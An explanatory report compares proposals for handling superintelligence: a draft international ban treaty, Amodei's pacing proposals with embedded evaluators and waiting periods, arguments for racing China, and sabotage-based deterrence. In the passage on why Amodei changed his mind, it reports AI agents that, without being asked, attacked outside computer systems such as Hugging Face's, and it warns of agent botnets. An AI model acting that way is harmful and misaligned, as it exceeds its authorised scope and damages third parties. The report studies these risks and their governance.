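Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and lets inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services. Article XI gives a member accused of a violation five days to explain itself, after which the council can demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions.

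Article XII permits force as a last resort, including against states that never joined. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the limits are still low enough. Article XIV allows the council to amend the treaty and requires a review conference every three years.

The treaty has no end date. Under Article XV a member can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After withdrawing, it would remain subject to the use of force.

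### From two countries to nearly all

A pause by the United States alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody restrained other countries, the next competitor would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. So the two governments would need to get nearly every other country to join.

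They expect most states to follow once the United States and China have agreed, because those two governments can offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and can threaten sanctions. The strongest inducement is chips, since only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a country that stayed outside would gradually lose the means to build a frontier model. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is a diplomatic problem for any agreement that includes China. They suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

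The terms of membership may put some countries off, however. Two governments would hold the vetoes, approve every medium-sized training run in the world and amend the treaty without the other members' consent. France or India could reasonably demand a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues leave this to negotiation, but each new seat would add a veto.

They don't expect anyone to sign the whole text at once. They describe a hypothetical path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two countries then exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. Other countries begin to make similar disclosures on standard forms. Binding limits come later, once the two governments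 have tested ways to check how data centers use their chips.

This gradual approach is more realistic, but it takes time. Scher and colleagues also argue that delay makes a ban harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places and training gets cheaper. Miotti warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

### Costs that the authors concede

A ban would deprive people of any benefits that more capable AI might have brought. Existing models would keep working, but general-purpose AI would largely stop improving. The United States would give up its lead, because American companies could no longer use their larger supply of compute to build better models. Industry and financial markets would also lose, including suppliers counting on Anthropic's spending commitments.

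Both governments would also have to expose secrets. A company training a medium-sized model would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's data centers. The draft bars inspectors from taking data away and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centers. But rivals would most suspect cheating at the sites that states most want to protect.

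A government enforcing the ban could abuse its powers to track researchers, monitor computing and censor technical papers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is more dangerous to freedom because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This comparison holds only if somebody could control a superintelligence, which they doubt. If nobody could, the choice would be between a risk of abuse and a risk of extinction, and the case for the ban would depend on how likely extinction is.

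The paper also admits that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. The idea has gained supporters since the paper appeared, though few of them hold power. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban in September 2026, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

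More than 70 British MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Andy Burnham's government to back a ban, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that this wasn't the right approach. Two weeks later, Lord Wood answered a question about international regulation by describing how Britain shares information with other countries. He did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

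### States that refuse, and the danger of war

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a government would reject a ban only if its leaders didn't understand the threat. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they observe that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. A leader who still disagreed about the danger of AI would face a coalition of major powers whose leaders regarded any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own lives.

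North Korea is an awkward example for Scher and colleagues, who acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. It hasn't used those weapons, but with superintelligence, building the system is the dangerous step, so a ban that worked no better than the one on North Korean weapons would have failed completely.

This is why both the draft treaty and the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose allow for force. Article XII of the draft allows a member to sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centers if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence. The action must be proportionate and stop once the threat is gone. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must publicly explain its purpose. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think stating all this openly makes violations less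 likely, because nobody could misjudge the consequences.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for using force the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, the Israeli and American air strikes on it in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on data centers in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. Force might therefore hold smaller states to the ban, but the two countries most able to break it would have to keep believing that it served their interests. The same applies to withdrawal, because nobody could force either of them to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues mention a possible remedy, built-in switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but they left it out of the draft.

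War could also start by mistake. A member may act on its own evidence before the council considers the case, and the United States or China could then veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate wouldn't bind a country that never joined.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated. Their argument is persuasive if the alternative is near-certain extinction, but much less so if the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the evidence is uncertain and the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

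### Methods that get around the limits

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes an unregistered 16-chip cluster two years to train today would take about eight months with next year's methods and less than three months with the following year's. A single discovery can have an even larger effect. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required to about a seventh.

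The restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, and the technical body could lower the limits when it found signs of progress. But research is much harder to monitor than a data center. The authors concede that a small group working on a new kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and that the treaty would fail if an approach that needed far less compute succeeded. They considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country that broke the ban might need a decade to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI, so a violator with a large data center could move quickly.

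One of their assumptions is also weaker now. They concentrated on training because, in August 2025, running existing models didn't seem likely to contribute much to building a superintelligence. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the coding at frontier developers. A ban adopted now would probably have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, and they say that controls on existing models would be more intrusive and harder to verify.

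### Whether the ban would ever end

Scher and colleagues want the ban to last as long as the danger does, which they think could be decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the system. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

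Critics might reasonably fear that the ban would never end. Nobody can prove that an unprecedented system is safe, and each added condition gives opponents of lifting the ban another reason to wait. Ending it would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep it in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders could choose a shorter halt, and that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

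AI might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research, as OpenAI and Anthropic have hoped. Some advocates of a ban consider this an irresponsible gamble, since people would have to trust the work of systems that might not be aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence, and think that eighty years might be enough.

The ban might also end because it stopped working. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders could suspect a secret project. Those leaders would then have to decide whether to keep the treaty and risk losing to that project, or abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves.

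## The case for a coordinated slowdown short of a ban

Pacing would let AI development continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Its supporters share many of the fears behind the proposed ban, but they think careful developers can make the risks small and that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable.

The best-known version of this case comes from Dario Amodei, whose own company would have to slow down. He made it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and followed it in November with an outline for legislation.

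### Why Amodei changed his mind

Anthropic's strategy had been to compete at the frontier while showing that a careful company could succeed. By September Amodei had concluded that this was no longer enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that AI agents from OpenAI had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

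The damage was minor, but Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own, and a single incident can't show how fast the danger is growing. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

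### What the extra time is for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major developer paused, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI the same year.

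Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that even one or two extra years of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

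This is a good answer for laboratory research. But governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and develop ways of checking compliance, and three years later they still had no laws or checks that could slow frontier AI development.

### Three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. The first is for each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for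 anyone else, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate to adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help where the law impedes this.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China. ABC News describes possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares this agreement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going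 from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

One weakness of the comparison is that a country with fewer missiles than its rival can still deter an attack, while a country slightly slower at developing AI might fall far behind if recursive self-improvement makes small leads grow. A speed limit would therefore have to bind both sides at nearly the same time.

### Support inside the companies

Employees of the leading developers had already made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They write that industry, governments and society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

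The text had 1,134 signatories on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number soon reached 1,171, and by mid-September it was nearly 1,400, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. The text leaves open whether or when anyone should slow down, which probably helped it attract so many people. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

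Amodei's essay went further, and other AI leaders welcomed it. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right," as Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'*. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, but Musk's statement included no specific commitment. Several days later, Leicht had seen little substantive engagement with Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry.

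### The five legislative principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a US law with five elements that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
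3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government would set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model that crossed one unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The rules on internal use matter because recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, possibly months before the public saw the resulting model. Most product regulation begins only when a company wants to sell something.

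Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability alone would not be enough because the incentives are misaligned.

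### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit is a waiting period. When a company finishes a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Meanwhile, research continues with the older models.

Suppose again that research speed doubles with each generation while the work gets no harder, so that the first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the company waits two months after finishing the first model before using it for research, it works at the old speed during that time and gets as much done as it could have in one month with the new model.

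| Generation | Months without a wait | Months with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 22.5 | 25.5 |

The wait lengthens the second generation by a sixth and the fourth by two-thirds, so it has the most effect when progress is fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. By the fifth generation, the company would finish a new model before it was allowed to use the previous one for research. But the total delay over four generations is only three months, because the older model is never far behind the newer one.

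More detailed estimates are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by roughly two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so its figure for superintelligence is not independent evidence.

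All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period would achieve less than the six-month pause the 2023 letter called for, unless the agency made the wait much longer or the other principles also slowed development.

Anthropic's voluntary version is weaker still. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, though safety and security teams may use it immediately. Gould and Bostock estimate that this will delay superintelligence by 37 days. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to better protect it against theft and improve its alignment. Lifland estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks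 that figure is slightly too low.

*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Anthropic describes all these steps as experiments, so it could end them.

### What to measure, and who measures it

A slowdown needs some quantity to limit, and the industry hasn't agreed on one. Leicht suggests several candidates: what models can do, how companies use their compute, and how they divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones.

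Capability is most directly tied to the danger, but it is the hardest to measure. A model that leads on one benchmark may trail on another, and a company could keep its scores just below a threshold. Officials would also have to judge whether improvements in safety matched a gain in capability. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature.

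He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. A cap would also slow research before anyone had built a dangerous model. But better methods let researchers do more with the same chips, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, as they would with the training limits in the draft treaty.

The length of a waiting period is easy to measure, but the terms the rule depends on are harder to define. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. Training models on human feedback, for example, was partly a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

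Embedded evaluators are the most obvious people to do the checking, though Leicht mentions that government agencies could do it instead, or competitors could inspect one another. Any of them will need better tools, because the science of verification is still at an early stage.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay better models, a prosecutor could call them a cartel that withholds improved products from customers.

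Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. The two statements are compatible because a company can let evaluators in or delay its own model without making an agreement with a competitor. Companies in many industries also write safety standards together, though they need to be careful how they do it. An agreed limit on the speed of progress carries the greatest legal risk, but it is also the part of pacing that would do most to end the race.

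Congress could remove much of this risk by imposing the limit itself, since a company that obeys a statute hasn't conspired with its rivals. An antitrust exemption would be quicker, but it would let the companies negotiate the terms among themselves. Until Congress acts, opponents of pacing can use antitrust law against it. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust provisions to stop the industry from coordinating, and in September Trump showed no interest in a slowdown.

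### Companies that set their own pace

Karpf, who has spent years dissecting the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion.

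The November essay partly answers him. In it, Amodei proposes letting the government block models and warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But the law he wants doesn't exist, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Until Congress acts, the company decides how long it waits. Karpf's objection has some force because in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise to pause.

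A slowdown may also favor whoever is ahead. Amodei promotes coordinated pacing as a way to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Companies and governments that are behind could conclude that agreeing to it would keep them behind.

Whether a slowdown helps the leading company depends on the policy. If every company cut its research compute by the same proportion, their ranking would probably change little. A waiting period falls first on the company with the most capable new model, and its rivals can catch up while it waits. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, investors didn't seem worried. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one morning's price is weak evidence about who will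 win.

### Bringing China in

The same objection is more serious between countries. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The United States could therefore adopt a 60-day waiting period alone and probably remain ahead, but it could not safely take an extra year or two unless China slowed down too. Beijing dismissed Amodei's first essay as fearmongering.

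*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the view that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. The threat would work even if China didn't share American fears about AI, as long as it valued the trade more than the chance of winning the race.

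A threat of this kind has to be conditional. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while also "holding the line on export controls". Chip controls that stay in place whatever China does may slow China down, but they give it no reason to sign. Washington would have to threaten something new, or offer to lift a restriction in return for compliance. China could also retaliate against American trade, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI might accept large economic losses to get it.

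Wagman's proposal relies on shared warning signs and on enforceable ways to slow development that don't require the parties to trust each other. One advantage of such an approach is that governments needn't agree today on how dangerous AI is. They would only have to agree on what evidence would justify slowing down, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and on what happens then. Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their models, and an agreement made in advance could save time if it does.

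The first country to see a warning sign may also have the strongest reason to hide it. A slowdown mechanism that doesn't depend on trust would have to work even if that country stayed silent, so each side would need its own way to detect the problem and some leverage over the other's compute or trade. A warning could also come too late if the first clear sign of danger were a system that nobody could stop.

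### Whether a slower race ends in the same place

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50, but revised this to 85 after the November essay. In his analogy, the driver needs to stop, because a slower car still goes over the edge. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can control, a 14-day wait for each generation would postpone the disaster by at most 84 days.

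The comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing on the way. Amodei argues that driving slower gives researchers time to find the edge and steer away from it. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. He adds that by racing to set an example on safety, Anthropic pushes its competitors to build superintelligence sooner.

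Lifland takes a position between pacing and a permanent ban. He doubts that researchers will know how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the work, and expects that they need many years. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

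Amodei replies that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and how long China would wait, and less about whether to build a system known to be unsafe.

The fifth principle could bring them closer together. If regulators strictly blocked models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities, and researchers couldn't make the necessary progress, frontier development would stop until they could. Pacing would then amount to a conditional ban. If regulators relaxed the threshold because a rival was catching up, development would continue toward the disaster Häggström warns about.

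## The case for staying ahead instead of slowing down

Many American officials see China catching up as a reason not to slow down. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, keep its lead and manage the dangers along the way.

### What a one-sided slowdown gives away

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said an AI moratorium would make the United States "lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the same month that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

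The strongest form of the argument for staying ahead is that a slowdown binds only the developers and countries that accept it, and these are likely to be the more careful ones. The others would keep working, and the world would get the same technology slightly later, from people who worry less about its dangers. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

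Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence would decide the military balance and urged the United States to build it before China did. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build AGI.

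The argument is strong against a long slowdown by one country, but much weaker against a slowdown that both countries accept or one shorter than the leader's head start. It also assumes that China is racing toward superintelligence. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI and want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for industry, health care, research and government. But a Chinese company could build superintelligence without its government planning it.

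Johnson accepts some precautions. In a March speech published by the Office of the Speaker of the House (2026), he promised to "move at the speed that victory demands" and to regulate only where necessary. In September he supported independent auditors and more transparency, and said companies should slow down if they wanted to, but he rejected a moratorium and an international agency.

### How much safety a lead can buy

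Some people want a lead because they care about safety. A developer that is far ahead can stop to investigate a strange test result, while one in a close contest may lose first place by doing so. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a margin for safety that a lead of one or two months would not.

A lead gives developers a limited amount of extra time. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and China's pace doesn't change. American developers could stop for nine months before China caught up, or work at half speed for 18 months and cover nine months' worth of progress. Either way, they would have nine extra months. They would have fewer if China sped up, and none if China stole their best model.

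A company acting alone can't use all of America's lead over China to wait. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory, it can wait only two months before OpenAI catches up. The leading American companies could use the other seven months only if they all waited together, under a law or an agreement. Johnson would leave the decision to each company, so most of the national lead would go unused.

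Leading developers have sometimes held back a product. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release to do safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and captured the market. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months on safety and other work before releasing it, though it launched ChatGPT in the meantime.

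Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and he links to one of his own posts on X as support. The 2022 delay and the six-week postponement he announced in November 2026 are both good evidence for the claim, since the company lost time against close rivals each time.

But a developer can give up some of its commercial lead without slowing dangerous research. Holding back a finished product costs it sales, while research on the next one continues. Lifland estimates that even the postponed training will barely delay dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, when it could have used its position to test whether other developers would pause too. Leading developers have given up parts of their leads to be cautious, but none has publicly stopped its frontier research long enough to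 use up its lead.

Taking the lead can also bring superintelligence sooner. Amodei argues that a company in front has more influence on its competitors' safety practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a careful company's success speeds up everyone's progress by six months, and the company later pauses for six weeks, the world still has less time than if the company had stayed out of the race.

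### What delay costs

A slowdown would also postpone the good that AI could do. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that better science might cure. During the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period, about 21 million people would die. Superintelligence could save only some of them, and not immediately, since new medicines would still have to be tested and manufactured.

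In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to weigh these deaths against the danger. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended aging, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy young adult, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. On those assumptions, building it would increase their life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97 percent.

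That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, and most supporters of a slowdown want to build it later. The lives lost to a year's delay would be at most those of the people who die that year, about 0.75 percent of the world's population. The delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and supporters of a slowdown think a year of alignment work could reduce it by far more. Bostrom's fuller models include progress on safety, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

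Bostrom's answer depends on counting only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted future generations too, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The economic cost of delay depends on how much people value extra wealth once they are already rich. The economist Charles Jones showed in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that, under one standard assumption, very fast growth could justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls more quickly as people get richer, the acceptable risk becomes very small, unless AI also lengthens lives. The case against delay therefore depends more on medical advances than on economic growth.

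### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A lead also gives rivals a reason to attack. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* to turn that danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later joined Meta.

The argument starts from the fear of domination. A country that alone had superintelligence might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and no promise of peaceful intentions would reassure them. Rivals would also be in danger if the country lost control of its system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that rivals could act on this fear, because frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most laboratories have weak security,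 and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

The threat is to sabotage the rival's AI project. The sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers or power supplies, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does research entirely on its own. Ordinary AI development, and research in which AI only assists people, would continue.

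Hendrycks and his co-authors expect stability because governments would have little reason to bid for dominance if they knew their rivals could ruin the attempt. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of action before the superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They want governments to discuss their red lines, agree on the steps of escalation, allow inspections and avoid fortifying their data centers. Under their proposal, sabotage would keep the situation stable for some years, until inspections could replace it.

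If MAIM worked, no country could turn a lead in AI into dominance. Countries could still compete for customers and for a modest lead, but the United States would have to give up the decisive victory that Aschenbrenner hoped for. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative that would let the United States keep seeking that victory. It would fortify its data centers, hide how far its research has come, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

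### Where deterrence could fail

Automated AI research arrives gradually, which makes it harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, and its developers can improve it further after training. Spies would have to judge abilities that even the developers find hard to predict. Inspectors could help, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to get them admitted, and that threat is weak until somebody can detect a violation. Abecassis adds that an intelligence recursion might be over before anyone could respond.

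Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But an attack that shuts down a power grid is obvious afterwards, whereas an outsider would find it hard to tell how much of the developers' research still depends on people, because AI already writes much of their code.

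Sabotage may also slow a project without stopping it. MIRI's Abecassis notes that developers can return to an earlier copy of a damaged model, and that the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises he knew of, players often sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly. Rehman and his co-authors at RAND, a research organization, argue in a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

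A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show when a threat is strong enough. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of success, *I* is the cost of trying, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Nuclear weapons make *D* enormous and *π* tiny, so hardly any prize is large enough to justify a strike.

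The same formula can describe a race under threat of sabotage, with *π* as the chance that the project survives. Suppose the project costs 10 and has a one-in-ten chance. If the saboteurs destroy only the project, *D* is zero, and racing is worthwhile for any prize above 100. If they also inflict damage worth 100, the prize must exceed 1,000. World domination might be worth more than 100 to an ambitious government, so Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to threaten much more than the AI project, which would make MAIM far more dangerous.

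Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A government that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If it fortifies its data centers and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions to others. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but a weaker argument that it would keep the peace.

Escalation is the most serious danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that attacking an American data center was more dangerous than letting the United States win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary because chips and methods keep improving.

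Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race would create. A weaker power such as Russia might start a preventive war if it saw no other way to stop a rival, and agreed steps of escalation would give it other options. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports part of this, finding that a race would itself make a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war. Their reply is persuasive if the alternative to MAIM is an unrestrained race, but not if the two governments could agree to slow down without threatening each other's data centers.

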